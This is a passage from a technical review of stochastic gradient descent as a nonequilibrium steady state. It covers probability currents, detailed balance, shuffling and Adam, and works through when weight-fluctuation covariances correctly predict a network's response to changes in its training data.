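Detailed balance holds exactly when the gradient-noise covariance $C$ and the Hessian $H$ commute, because $H^{-1}C$ must be symmetric to be a covariance matrix, and it is symmetric only if $HC=CH$. Geometrically, the loss must have a set of principal curvature directions along which the noise is uncorrelated.

For two directions with curvatures $h_1$ and $h_2$, the strength of the circulation is proportional to

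$$\frac{h_1-h_2}{h_1+h_2}\,C_{12}.$$

The entropy production is zero if the curvatures are equal or the noise in the two directions is uncorrelated. Otherwise the noise pushes the weights along a slanted line, and they return faster in the steeper direction, which produces a loop. If the curvatures are 1 and 3 and the noise is equally strong in both directions with correlation $r$, the entropy production is $r^2/(1-r^2)$ per unit of training time. For $r=1/2$ this is one third, whatever the learning rate and batch size. Weaker noise makes the loops smaller but does not bring the system closer to detailed balance.

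The learning rate and batch size appear in the equation for $\Sigma$ only as the ratio $\eta/S$. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) defines its equilibrium solution as one with detailed balance, and found that an image classifier had similar learning curves when the learning rate and batch size changed by the same factor. This does not show that SGD is in equilibrium, because *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* (Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues, 2023) derives the same scaling for steady states with currents.

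Even if $C$ and $H$ commute, the steady state need not be a Gibbs distribution. If $C$ is proportional to $H$, no current flows and the weights have the same variance in every direction, whereas in a Gibbs distribution the variance would be inversely proportional to the curvature. This difference affects which responses the covariance can predict, even without a current.

In *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, Gross, Raulf and Räth work out how close a linear network comes to detailed balance when it learns from noisy labels produced by another linear network. With unlimited examples, $C$ becomes proportional to $H$ and detailed balance is exact. With finitely many, the label noise mixes the directions of curvature and currents appear. These currents are strongest when there are about as many examples as weights. Formulas with and without the detailed-balance assumption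 give similar weight covariances when there are at least two examples per weight, but below that only the formula with currents matches the simulations. The variance becomes nearly equal in all directions only at about 100 examples per weight.

### Looking for currents

Chaudhari and Soatto argue that SGD's most likely paths in deep networks are closed loops. They measured the gradient-noise covariance in several image classifiers and found that only 0.3 to 2% of its eigenvalues were distinguishable from zero, so the noise is confined to a small fraction of the possible directions. Their argument relies on this anisotropy and assumes a unique steady state and a circulating force without sources or sinks.

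To look for the loops, they trained a small network on reduced images of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. They recorded the weights after every epoch except the first 1,000. The changes in the weights contained slow oscillations, and each weight stayed correlated with its past values over long intervals.

These observations are consistent with loops but do not establish them. In any steady state, the correlation of one weight with itself is the same forwards and backwards in time, so it cannot reveal a current. A slow drift would also produce low-frequency motion, and the size of the gradient fell by about a factor of three during the run.

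Adhikari and colleagues measured circulation more directly. For each pair of weights, they calculated the area the path swept out around the minimum, counting anticlockwise motion as positive and clockwise motion as negative. A current makes this area grow steadily, and the average area swept per step measures the circulation. This average is zero when there is no current.

The experiments used a 7-weight network that fitted a curve to 200 points, and a 490-weight linear classifier of handwritten digits. Over 10 to 100 million steps, the covariances and circulation closely matched the theory for a quadratic minimum. The mean entropy production was positive and grew in proportion to the length of the path. Short stretches of the path sometimes ran against the circulation, but they were rarer than their reversals by the factor the theory predicts.

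This is strong evidence that SGD can settle into a steady state with currents. However, the experiments used conditions that favoured the theory: small networks, a penalty on large weights that kept the weights from drifting away, and constant, very low learning rates. They do not show that a large network reaches such a state during ordinary training.

### Drawing minibatches with or without replacement

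The standard theory assumes that SGD draws each minibatch independently, so an example may appear in two successive minibatches. Most training code instead shuffles the data and uses every example once per epoch. Adhikari and colleagues found that shuffling reduced the elements of the weight covariance, measured at the end of each epoch, by about four orders of magnitude in both networks they studied.

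Within an epoch, the minibatch errors largely cancel because together the minibatches contain the whole dataset. They would cancel completely if the weights stood still. Since the weights move between steps, the order of the minibatches leaves a small residue. If an epoch has $n$ steps, the formulas of Adhikari and colleagues imply that shuffling multiplies the variance in a direction with curvature $h$ by about

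$$\frac{(\eta nh)^2}{12}.$$

A direction that relaxes by 3% per epoch then fluctuates with a variance about 13,000 times smaller.

Shuffling also moves the centre of the distribution slightly away from the minimum of the loss, by an amount proportional to the learning rate. Currents remain but are much weaker. Two runs with the same loss, learning rate and batch size can therefore have very different fluctuations, and one cannot calculate an effective temperature from those settings alone.

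### Do the weights vary more in flat directions?

In a Gibbs distribution near a minimum, the weights vary most along the directions in which the loss is flattest. Feng and Tu reported the opposite for SGD in 2021. Among the main directions of weight fluctuation, the variance was smaller along those in which the loss was flatter, which later authors call the inverse variance-flatness relation.

The finding rules out a Gibbs distribution with one temperature and the training loss as its energy, but it does not show that a current flows. When $C$ and $H$ commute, the variance in each direction is proportional to the noise divided by the curvature. If one direction has curvature 1 and noise 1, and another has curvature 10 and noise 100, the steeper direction has ten times the variance, even though no current flows. Adhikari and colleagues reach the same conclusion with an alternative training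 rule, the earthquake model, which is in equilibrium on a different loss landscape and still produces the inverse relation.

Shuffling may contribute to the effect, because the factor of $h^2$ suppresses fluctuations most in flat directions. Gross, Raulf and Räth find another cause in two-layer linear networks, which show the relation because the weights in each layer affect both the gradient and its noise in the other layer. A single-layer linear network does not generally show it.

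### An algorithm close to detailed balance

Breaking detailed balance need not make much practical difference. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics*, Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues (2023) studied how to colour a network of points so that no two linked points share a colour. The energy is the number of links that join points of the same colour. Their algorithm proposes a new colour for one point, checks a random fraction $B$ of the links, and accepts the change if the energy on those links does not rise.

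They compared it with the Metropolis algorithm, which satisfies detailed balance. Metropolis checks every link and accepts a rise $\Delta E$ in the energy with probability $e^{-\Delta E/T}$. For each $B$, they chose the temperature at which both algorithms reached the same energy plateau. With $B=0.92$ and $T=0.49$, the energy fell in nearly the same way in both. The mean and spread of the time needed to find the hidden solution also matched for problems with 1,000 to 100,000 points.

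The match is close but inexact because the minibatch algorithm can accept two changes with different probabilities even when they raise the energy by the same amount. With $B=0.92$, the probability of accepting a change that creates one bad link is 0.08, the chance of not checking that link. The probability is about 0.14 for a change that creates two bad links and repairs one, which also raises the energy by one. Metropolis at $T=0.49$ accepts both changes with probability 0.13. Angelini and colleagues prove that their algorithm breaks detailed balance but suggest that it satisfies the condition approximately on average.

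The result shows that a single temperature can describe some effects of minibatch noise well. Its relevance to neural networks is limited because the algorithm has no gradients or continuous weights, and its noise comes from ignoring links chosen uniformly at random. Another limitation is that Angelini and colleagues matched energies and search times, not responses to a perturbation.

### Momentum and Adam

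With momentum, each step also depends on previous steps, so the state includes a velocity as well as the weights. *Stochastic gradient descent with random learning rate* (2020) writes the Fokker–Planck equation for both and assumes equilibrium to obtain an effective temperature that depends on the learning rate, batch size and momentum. Yaida's balance for momentum requires only a steady state and uses the average squared velocity in place of the squared gradient.

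For small learning rates, a momentum of $m$ has roughly the same effect as dividing the learning rate by $1-m$. A typical momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effective learning rate by about ten. This changes the overall strength of the noise but not its directions relative to the curvature, so momentum does not in general restore detailed balance.

Adam, a widely used alternative to plain SGD, combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. Leaving out the momentum and treating these step sizes as a fixed matrix $G$, the condition for zero current becomes

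$$HGC=CGH .$$

If $G$ were the inverse of $C$, this would always hold, and the noise would also be proportional to the mobility, as the Einstein relation requires. Adam instead uses roughly the inverse square root of each weight's mean squared gradient. When the noise is independent between weights, this scaling makes the noise equally strong for every weight but gives the weights different mobilities, so no single temperature relates noise to mobility.

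### Training beyond a single minimum

The theory of currents near a minimum has changed little since 2017. Huang and Deng's 2026 review likewise describes SGD as a process that can settle into a nonequilibrium steady state. Newer work has mostly studied cases where the noise varies across weight space or the weights move between solutions.

Ziyin, Li and Ueda derive exact steady-state distributions for a class of deep linear networks with noise that depends on the weights. In these networks, SGD does not visit every solution that has the same loss, and its final state can depend on where it started. Corlouer and colleagues derive steady-state distributions for another class of linear networks and find an approximately Gibbs form when the labels are noisy. They assume detailed balance and treat each learned feature as a separate one-dimensional process. A one-dimensional process confined near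 a minimum cannot have circulating currents, so their result does not rule out currents between features.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, identify a boundary between settings in which training converges and settings in which it does not. They propose that probability currents in weight space help create this boundary.

Changing the learning rate may change which solution a network occupies as well as how much it fluctuates there, unlike a change of temperature around a fixed minimum. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with Adam to reverse sequences in which 5% of the target tokens were corrupted, then raised or lowered the learning rate by a factor of five after 1,000 steps. The higher rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, whereas in a linear model it led to larger ones. Their explanation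 is that finite steps act like an additional force towards regions where the updates are small. A linear model has only one minimum, so it cannot move to one with smaller updates, but a transformer has many directions in which it can move towards such regions.

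## When does the training noise make a covariance give the wrong response?

To avoid running a separate sampler, one could treat the weights that SGD visits late in training as samples and use their covariances to predict the effect of a change in the data. Whether this works depends on how strong the gradient noise is in each direction. We can see where it fails in a model with two weights, where every quantity has a simple formula.

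### The two-weight model

Measure both weights from the minimum and let the average loss be $\tfrac12 w^\top Hw$. To keep the formulas short, let each minibatch contain a single example, so that the gradient noise has covariance $C$. The equation for the steady covariance $\Sigma$ of the weights near a minimum is then

$$H\Sigma+\Sigma H=\eta\,C .$$

Adding the same linear term, $-f\cdot w$, to the loss of every example applies a constant force $f$ to the weights. Every gradient changes by the same amount, so the noise doesn't change. The average gradient is now zero at $w=H^{-1}f$, and the mean of the weights moves there regardless of the noise strength. The equilibrium estimate of this shift is $\Sigma f/T$, because for a Gibbs distribution the response of one weight to a force on another is their covariance divided by the temperature.

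The estimate equals the true shift for every force only if $\Sigma=TH^{-1}$. Putting this into the equation for $\Sigma$ gives

$$C=\frac{2T}{\eta}\,I ,$$

so the noise must be isotropic: equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated between weights. Chaudhari and Soatto state the same condition for losses of any shape. Under their assumptions, the steady-state density has the training loss in its exponent if and only if the noise covariance is a constant multiple of the identity.

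Giving one training example slightly more weight amounts to applying a uniform force to the network's parameters if the example's gradient hardly varies over the region in which the parameters fluctuate.

### Isotropic noise

If two weights have curvatures of 1 and 0.1, the learning rate is 0.1 and $C=I$, then the temperature is $\eta/2=0.05$ and the weights have variances of 0.05 and 0.5. Dividing these variances by the temperature gives the true responses, 1 and 10.

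This agreement holds only for small steps. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) treats the continuous-time equation for $\Sigma$ as an approximation to the exact discrete-step equation, which here has an extra term $-\eta H\Sigma H$ on the left. With that term, the steeper weight has a variance of 0.0526, and the estimate of its response is 5% too high. At a learning rate of 1, the estimate would be double the true response.

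The noise must also be the same at all values of the weights. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, analyse a single weight whose curvature varies randomly from one minibatch to the next, so that the noise grows with distance from the minimum. Suppose the curvature has mean 1 and variance 10, the noise at the minimum has variance 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Their formula then gives the weight a variance of 0.111. A unit force still moves the weight's mean by 1, but dividing this variance by 0.05, the temperature inferred from the noise at the minimum, predicts a shift of 2.2. If the variance of the curvature rises to 19.5, the variance of the weight grows without limit, although the standard diffusion approximation gives a value of 2.

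*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) does not count minibatch noise as a temperature. It accepts that one can define effective temperatures for SGD, but argues that none of them can replace a real temperature in the equilibrium theory of how systems escape from minima.

### Noise proportional to the curvature

Let $C=cH$, so that steep directions are noisy and flat ones quiet. The solution is

$$\Sigma=\frac{\eta c}{2}\,I .$$

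Both weights fluctuate equally, and no current flows.

With curvatures of 1 and 0.01, a unit force moves the steep weight by 1 and the flat weight by 100. The equilibrium estimate of the response is $\eta c/(2T)$ for both. If $T$ is chosen to give the right response for the steep weight, the estimate for the flat weight is 100 times too small. Choosing $T$ to fit the flat weight instead makes the estimate for the steep weight 100 times too large. The best compromise between these temperatures gives estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten for both weights.

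The estimate is correct for a single direction with curvature $h_i$ if the temperature is $T_i=h_i\Sigma_{ii}$. When $C$ and $H$ commute, this temperature equals $\eta C_{ii}/2$ along their shared eigenvectors, so it measures the noise in each of those directions. Here it is $\eta c/2$ for the steep weight and a hundredth of that for the flat one.

The mismatch can reverse the sign of a predicted influence between examples. To leading order, the covariance of two examples' losses is $\nabla\ell_i^\top\Sigma\nabla\ell_j$. If $\Sigma$ is proportional to the identity, this is proportional to the dot product of the gradients, which contains no information about curvature. Suppose the gradients are $(1,\,0.2)$ and $(1,\,-0.2)$, and the curvatures along the two axes are 1 and 0.01. The dot product is 0.96, which suggests that training harder on one example would lower the loss on the other. But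 the correct expression, $\nabla\ell_i^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j$, is $1-0.04\times100=-3$, so the loss on the other example would rise.

### Correlated noise

Return to curvatures of 1 and 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, and give both weights noise of variance 1 with a correlation of one half:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.045\\0.045&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

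At $T=0.05$ the estimates of each weight's response to a force on itself, 1 and 10, are correct. An experimenter who tested the weights one at a time would find the same effective temperature for both and might conclude that the system was in equilibrium.

The covariance gives the wrong cross-response. A unit force on the first weight does not move the mean of the second, because the Hessian does not couple them. The covariance instead gives a shift of $0.045/0.05=0.91$, nearly as large as the first weight's response to the same force. No finite temperature removes this error, since the covariance is positive and the true response is zero. The two weights covary only because the same minibatches disturb both.

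Giving each weight its own temperature cannot account for the pattern of errors. For a force in the direction $(1,\,0.32)$, the estimate is exact at a temperature of 0.064, and for $(1,\,-0.32)$ it is exact at 0.036. For a force in any other direction, the predicted shift has the wrong direction at every temperature. In *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, Itin (2026) similarly argues that in larger networks, independent temperatures for interacting groups of weights do not in general describe their fluctuations.

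The current in this example does not cause the false cross-response. If both curvatures are 1, $C$ and $H$ commute and the current vanishes. The covariance of the two weights is then 0.025, so the estimated cross-response at $T=0.05$ is 0.5, while the true one is still zero.

### A current that does no harm

The opposite situation, a current without an error, is also possible. Start from Langevin dynamics with isotropic noise and add a drift that circulates:

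$$dw=-(I+J)\,\nabla L\,dt+\sqrt{2T}\,dW,\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The added drift, $-J\nabla L$, carries the weights along contours of equal loss, so it breaks detailed balance but leaves the Gibbs density unchanged.

Ichiki and Ohzeki (2015), in *Full-order fluctuation-dissipation relation for a class of non-equilibrium steady states*, describe this rotational drift and a second drift that also preserves the Gibbs distribution. The second drives each variable round a ring, faster where the density is lower. Designers of sampling algorithms add such drifts on purpose. The review *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) explains that they help a sampler cross regions of low probability quickly. *Adaptive Non-reversible Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2020) adjusts the antisymmetric matrix while the sampler runs to speed up convergence.

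With curvatures of 1 and 0.1 and a temperature of 0.05, the variances are 0.05 and 0.5, as in the previous example, but the covariance is now zero. If a change in the data adds $-f\cdot w$ to the loss, the drift becomes $-(I+J)(Hw-f)$, which vanishes at $H^{-1}f$, the new mean predicted from the covariance. The entropy production is 1.1 per unit of time, compared with 0.25 for SGD with correlated noise. By that measure the circulating sampler is more than four times as far from detailed balance, yet its static estimate has no error. As with the particle that circles the origin, the estimate is exact only if the change moves the centre of the circulation along with the minimum.

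The density is also preserved only when the drift has a special form. *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (Godrèche and Luck, 2018) studies a row of interacting spins in which each spin may respond more strongly to its neighbour on one side. This asymmetry changes the steady-state distribution when the row is open, but not when its ends are joined to form a ring.

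### Why detailed balance is the wrong criterion

The static relation requires a steady state whose density has the loss in its exponent, with one temperature, both before and after the change in the data. Detailed balance is neither sufficient nor necessary. The relation fails when the noise is proportional to the curvature, even though no current flows, and it holds for the circulating sampler, which lacks detailed balance.

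For plain SGD near a quadratic minimum with constant noise, this condition requires isotropic noise, which rules out a current. So if there is a current, some covariances give the wrong response. If there is none, we know only that $C$ and $H$ commute, and the errors can still be of any size.

Detailed balance does matter for a different relation, in which a matrix takes the place of the temperature. In Godrèche and Luck's analysis, this role belongs to the diffusion matrix $D$, which for SGD is $\eta C/2$. Under detailed balance the true response is

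$$H^{-1}=\Sigma D^{-1}.$$

When the noise is proportional to the curvature, this formula gives the correct responses of 1 and 100, because each direction has its own temperature. But it requires measuring the noise as well as the weights, and $D$ has no inverse if some direction has no noise.

If a current flows, the matrix formula can be less accurate than a single temperature. In the example with correlated noise, it predicts that a unit force on the first weight changes that weight by 0.73 and the other by $-5.45$, when the correct changes are 1 and 0. Replacing $D$ with $H\Sigma$ corrects the formula. The two matrices differ by an antisymmetric part $Q$ that measures the current. We can find $H\Sigma$ without knowing the Hessian by measuring how quickly the correlation between the weights at two times begins to fall as the interval grows. Using $H\Sigma$ is equivalent to using the Agarwal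 formula with a Gaussian density whose covariance is $\Sigma$.

Other signs of equilibrium can mislead in the same way. In one image classifier, a relation resembling a Maxwell relation from thermodynamics agrees with measurements to within about 3%. Itin shows that the relation follows from a symmetry of the network, whose predictions don't change when certain groups of weights are rescaled. The proof requires neither a Gibbs distribution nor detailed balance, so the agreement is not evidence of either.

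### Changing the data also changes the noise

A uniform force leaves the noise alone, but most changes to the data do not. Consider one weight with loss $hw^2/2$ and gradient noise of variance $ch$, proportional to the curvature. Its variance is

$$\Sigma=\frac{\eta\,(ch)}{2h}=\frac{\eta c}{2}.$$

Raising the curvature makes the weight return to the minimum faster, but it also strengthens the noise, so $\Sigma$ does not change. Let the observable be the excess loss measured with the original curvature, $\varphi=h_0w^2/2$. Its average is $h_0\Sigma/2$ before and after the change, so the true response is zero.

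The derivative of the loss with respect to the curvature is $w^2/2$. For a Gaussian weight, $w^2$ has variance $2\Sigma^2$, and the covariance formula gives

$$-\frac1T\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{h_0w^2}{2},\,\frac{w^2}{2}\right)=-\frac{h_0\Sigma^2}{2T}=-\frac{\Sigma}{2},$$

where the last step uses $T=h_0\Sigma$, the temperature that fits the unperturbed fluctuations. With a single weight there is no anisotropy and no current. Before the change, the distribution of the weight is exactly the Gibbs distribution at that temperature. The formula fails because it holds the temperature fixed, whereas the change in the data raises the temperature in proportion to the curvature.

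Linear regression with noisy labels behaves this way. Suppose the label is a multiple of the input plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and half the inputs are 1 and half are 2. The curvature is the mean squared input, 2.5, and near the minimum the gradient noise has variance $2.5\sigma^2$. One can raise the larger input's share to 60% by drawing those examples more often, or by drawing both kinds equally often and multiplying the loss by 0.8 for the smaller input and 1.2 for the larger. Both methods give the same average loss but different gradient noise.

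| | Curvature | Variance of gradient noise | Variance of the weight, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2.5 | $2.5\sigma^2$ | 1 |
| Larger inputs drawn more often | 2.8 | $2.8\sigma^2$ | 1 |
| Losses multiplied by 0.8 and 1.2 | 2.8 | $3.2\sigma^2$ | 1.14 |
| Gibbs distribution at a fixed temperature | 2.8 | – | 0.89 |

No formula that depends only on the average loss can be right for both versions of SGD, because their average squared gradients differ. Multiplying an example's loss by a factor c multiplies its contribution to the average squared gradient by c², while drawing the example c times as often multiplies that contribution by c.

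The error is largest when every loss is multiplied by the same factor. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* notes that the weight covariance then grows by that factor, because the noise covariance grows by the square of the factor and the Hessian by the factor itself. Raising every loss by 10% therefore raises the average excess loss, measured on the original scale, by 10%. The covariance formula instead predicts a 10% fall, because in a Gibbs distribution at a fixed temperature, larger losses hold the weights closer to the minimum.

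When the loss has more than one minimum, how the change is applied can determine which one SGD ends up in. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, construct a loss with minima at $-1$ and $1$, each produced by one group in the data. The groups make up 40% and 60% of the population, respectively, so the minimum at $1$ is lower. But they make up 90% and 10% of the training set, so training has to correct for the imbalance.

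If SGD draws examples in the correct proportions, the minimum at 1 is stable at a learning rate of 0.5, and the mean squared distance from it is multiplied by 0.55 per step. If SGD instead draws from the unbalanced data and multiplies the rarer group's loss by 6, the mean squared distance grows by a factor of 1.30 per step. In a simulation, a run that started at 1.1 moved to the worse minimum within a few steps. Both methods have the same average loss and therefore the same Gibbs distribution.

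A change in the spread of the weights can matter even when their mean does not change. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) define the influence of an example as the change its removal makes to the whole distribution of trained models. In a small regression task, the example whose removal most increased the uncertainty of a prediction had only a modest effect on the prediction's mean. They also identified handwritten digits whose removal reduced the variance between training runs. Predicting such effects for SGD requires accounting for the noise as well as the loss.

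### Which case does real gradient noise resemble?

Of the four cases, noise proportional to the curvature most resembles real gradient noise. Gross, Raulf and Räth find that the noise is exactly proportional to the curvature in linear networks with unlimited data. Huang and Deng describe a general feature of deep learning, that noise is strongest where the loss is steepest. In vision and language models, Ignashin and colleagues observe that the noise in each direction is roughly proportional to the curvature plus a small constant.

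The small constant matters in flat directions. If it is 0.001, directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 have nearly equal variances, in a ratio of 1 to 1.1, but their responses differ 100-fold. Directions with curvatures far below 0.001 all have about the same noise, so a single temperature would fit them. That temperature would be about a thousand times lower than the one for the steepest direction. But SGD may never settle in these flat directions. Ignashin and colleagues find that the variance there keeps growing throughout the observed training.

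Real noise also contains some of the correlation that produces currents, though perhaps not much. In *Fluctuation-dissipation Type Theorem in Stochastic Linear Learning*, Han, Park and colleagues (2021) trained linear models on three standard image datasets. The largest entry of the circulating part $Q$ was 0.12, 0.096 and 0.045 times the largest entry of $D$, compared with 0.41 times in the two-weight example with correlated noise.

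Han and colleagues conclude that the circulating part is probably insignificant. That may be true for the currents, but a small $Q$ does not ensure an accurate response estimate. When the noise is proportional to the curvature, $Q$ is zero and the estimate is still wrong by a factor of 100. The "fluctuation-dissipation type theorem" that they verified is the equation for $\Sigma$ at the start of the two-weight model. It holds in any steady state of this kind, so their close agreement does not show that covariances predict responses.

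Networks that show the inverse variance-flatness relation depart further from equilibrium than proportional noise would imply. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes the relation as a power law in which variance rises with curvature. If variance were proportional to curvature, directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 would have variances in the ratio of 100 to 1 but true responses in the ratio of 1 to 100, so the covariances would rank the two directions in the wrong order.

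### When the samples come from a posterior

These errors in predicting the shift of the mean arise because the fluctuations come from SGD itself. A correctly sampled Gibbs posterior has covariance $TH^{-1}$ near the minimum, regardless of the gradient noise. In the correlated-noise example at $T=0.05$, the posterior covariance matrix has 0.05 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives the right responses, including the zero cross-response. Kreer and colleagues and the developers of susceptibilities aim to sample from this kind of posterior, with an added penalty, so the shape of SGD's noise during training is not direct evidence against their estimates.

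The distinction is easy to miss because Langevin samplers and SGD look alike. In one of their derivations, Mlodozeniec and colleagues model the final weights as a Gibbs distribution because it is the limit of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which "bears heavy resemblance to SGD". Their theorem holds despite the difference in noise because it concerns the zero-temperature limit, where the spread vanishes and only the movement of the minima matters.

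At a nonzero temperature, even a perfectly sampled posterior can give the wrong prediction of how the spread of SGD's weights will change. In the one-weight example, the posterior's response to a rise in curvature is exactly $-\Sigma/2$, but SGD's response is zero. This discrepancy is proportional to the temperature, so it is usually small compared with any shift in the minimum. It determines the outcome in the regression example only because inputs of 1 and 2 have the same best weight. If their best weights differed, drawing one input more often would move the minimum, and the means of the posterior and of SGD would both move with it.

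## What happens when fluctuation and response are compared in training itself?

The two-weight model takes the gradient noise as given. In real training, the noise depends on the data and the current weights, so testing the relation requires working out both fluctuation and response for the training process itself. Two theoretical studies have done this for models with a single layer of weights. In each, one temperature relates fluctuation to response when there is too much data for the model to fit exactly, but no positive temperature does so when the model can fit all the data.

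### A classifier that cannot fit its data

*The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Mignacco and Urbani, 2021) studies a classifier that separates two clusters of points. The points in each cluster are scattered equally in every direction around its centre. The classifier has one weight per input dimension and picks a cluster from the sign of the weighted sum of the inputs. An example's loss is zero if the classifier gets it right by a set margin, and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall. Some runs add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared weights to keep them small.

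Mignacco and Urbani did not train a network and push it. They used dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces a very large network with equations for one typical weight, subject to a random force that has the same statistics as the combined effect of everything else. The equations are exact in the limit of infinitely many weights, and they give both sides of the relation:

$$C(t,t')=\frac1N\sum_i w_i(t)\,w_i(t'),\qquad R(t,t')=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\delta w_i(t)}{\delta H_i(t')}.$$

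Here $N$ is the number of weights, and $H_i$ is a small force on weight $i$, applied by adding $-H_iw_i$ to the loss. They then plotted the integrated response against the correlation, as physicists do for glasses. In this plot, a straight line of slope $-1/T$ means a single temperature $T$.

In this model of ordinary SGD, each example enters each minibatch independently with probability $b$. With six examples per weight, $b=0.1$, a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda=1$, the plot was a straight line and the effective temperature was 0.015. As the learning rate increased, the line stayed straight and the temperature rose.

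The temperature was highest at intermediate batch sizes $b$ and fell towards zero as batches became very small or very large. The usual approximation, in which the temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, instead predicts a steady fall as batches grow.

At least part of the difference arises because their update rule sums the gradients of the chosen examples instead of averaging them. A smaller batch in their model therefore also means a smaller step. The variance of the noise is proportional to $b(1-b)$, which is largest at $b=0.5$ and vanishes when the minibatch contains no examples or all of them. Most training code averages the gradients, which makes the variance proportional to $(1-b)/b$, and this falls steadily as $b$ rises. Changing the batch size in standard code might therefore not produce the peak.

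### Minibatches that persist

Mignacco and Urbani also studied persistent SGD, in which an example that enters the minibatch stays there for a while. With $b=0.3$, a learning rate of 0.05 and an average absence of 2 time units, an example spends an average of about 17 steps in the minibatch and then 40 steps out of it.

The plot is now curved at short times, although training has reached a steady state. The line starts out vertical, which corresponds to a temperature of zero. While the minibatch stays the same, the error in the gradient hardly changes, so it moves the weights steadily in one direction. Their mean squared displacement grows as the square of the time, but the integrated response grows only in proportion to the time. The ratio of displacement to response, and with it the effective temperature, therefore rises from zero until the minibatch has been replaced. At longer times the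 line is straight.

The temperature on the straight part was about 0.2 in one worked case, compared with 0.015 for ordinary SGD. The two cases also differ in learning rate, batch size and amount of data, so persistence does not explain the whole gap. But when Mignacco and Urbani increased only the persistence time, from 0.5 to 8 units, the temperature rose throughout. Their explanation is that the classifier has time to fit its current examples, and when new ones replace them, it fits those badly and the gradient is suddenly large.

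Persistence is unusual in practice, but most people shuffle their data, which also correlates the noise over time. This correlation has the opposite sign, because an example that has just been used will not return until the next epoch. Neither algorithm in the study shuffles the data, so the straight line for ordinary SGD may not hold for the way most people train networks.

### When the data can be fitted

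With few enough examples and no penalty, the classifier can get every example right by the required margin. The gradient noise then vanishes, training stops, and the effective temperature falls to zero.

At zero temperature, the weights do not fluctuate, but they still respond to a force. Many settings of the weights have zero loss, and a small force can move the weights freely among them.

To compare noise levels in this regime, Mignacco and Urbani started two copies of the classifier from the same weights, trained them on different minibatches, and measured how far apart they ended up. The distance rose with the persistence time and peaked at intermediate batch sizes, as the temperature did for data that could not be fitted. The distance measures fluctuation between runs, but they did not compare it with a response.

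### Pushes that are never forgotten

*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) examines the same boundary in linear regression, where the calculation can be done by hand. A model with $d$ weights learns from $N$ examples whose labels come from another linear model plus noise. The inputs are again random and spread equally in all directions. Let $a=d/N$ be the number of weights per example. With no penalty on the weights, the relation holds for $a<1$ and fails for $a>1$.

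The result for $a<1$ is exact, but the fluctuations it concerns are unusual because they come from the starting weights, the data and the labels rather than from minibatch noise. Li and Goldenfeld remove minibatch noise by taking the learning rate to zero. In that limit, using only a fraction of the examples at each step merely slows training down. The effective temperature is half the mean squared difference between a starting weight and the corresponding true weight, so it does not depend on the learning rate or the batch size.

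One direction with curvature $h$ is enough to see where this temperature comes from. A starting displacement with mean square $c$ shrinks as $e^{-ht}$. The correlation in Li and Goldenfeld's formula is, in effect, added up over the whole run:

$$\int_0^\infty c\,e^{-ht}\,e^{-h(t+\tau)}\,dt=\frac{c}{2h}\,e^{-h\tau}.$$

Minus the derivative of this with respect to $\tau$ is $(c/2)\,e^{-h\tau}$, and the response to a brief push is $e^{-h\tau}$. Their ratio is $c/2$ whatever the curvature. Every direction has the same temperature because the starting weights are spread equally in all directions and so act as isotropic noise. The result therefore gives no evidence about whether the fluctuations of SGD around a minimum predict its response.

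For $a>1$ there are fewer examples than weights. The $N$ examples fix only $N$ combinations of the $d$ weights, and the loss is completely flat in the other $d-N$ directions. If something pushes the weights in a flat direction, no force brings them back. Averaged over all directions, the fraction of a brief push that remains for ever is

$$\frac{d-N}{d}=\frac{a-1}{a},$$

which is half at $a=2$ and nine tenths at $a=10$. The starting displacement in those directions remains for ever too, so the correlation stops changing. The equilibrium relation makes the response proportional to the rate at which the correlation changes, which is now zero, while the true response is $(a-1)/a$. No choice of temperature can repair this. A constant push has no final effect to predict, because it keeps the weights moving at a steady speed.

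This failure is not limited to small learning rates. In linear regression, the gradient of an example's loss is a multiple of its input vector, which has no component in a flat direction. Minibatch noise therefore never acts along flat directions, and SGD leaves the components of the weights in those directions at their initial values.

How much this matters depends on the perturbation. Giving more weight to an example already in the training set exerts no force in a flat direction, for the same reason, and it does not change the final parameters, since the model fits every example anyway. A new example usually does exert a force there, because its input usually has a component in the flat directions. If the model still has enough parameters, it will eventually fit the new example exactly, however little weight the example is given. A weight of 0.001 leads to the same final solution as a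 weight of 1, but takes about a thousand times longer. The final shift in the parameters is therefore not proportional to the example's weight, so no linear formula can predict it.

A penalty on the squared weights removes the permanent memory. It gives every direction a curvature of at least $\lambda$, and what was a permanent response decays as

$$\frac{a-1}{a}\,e^{-\lambda\tau}.$$

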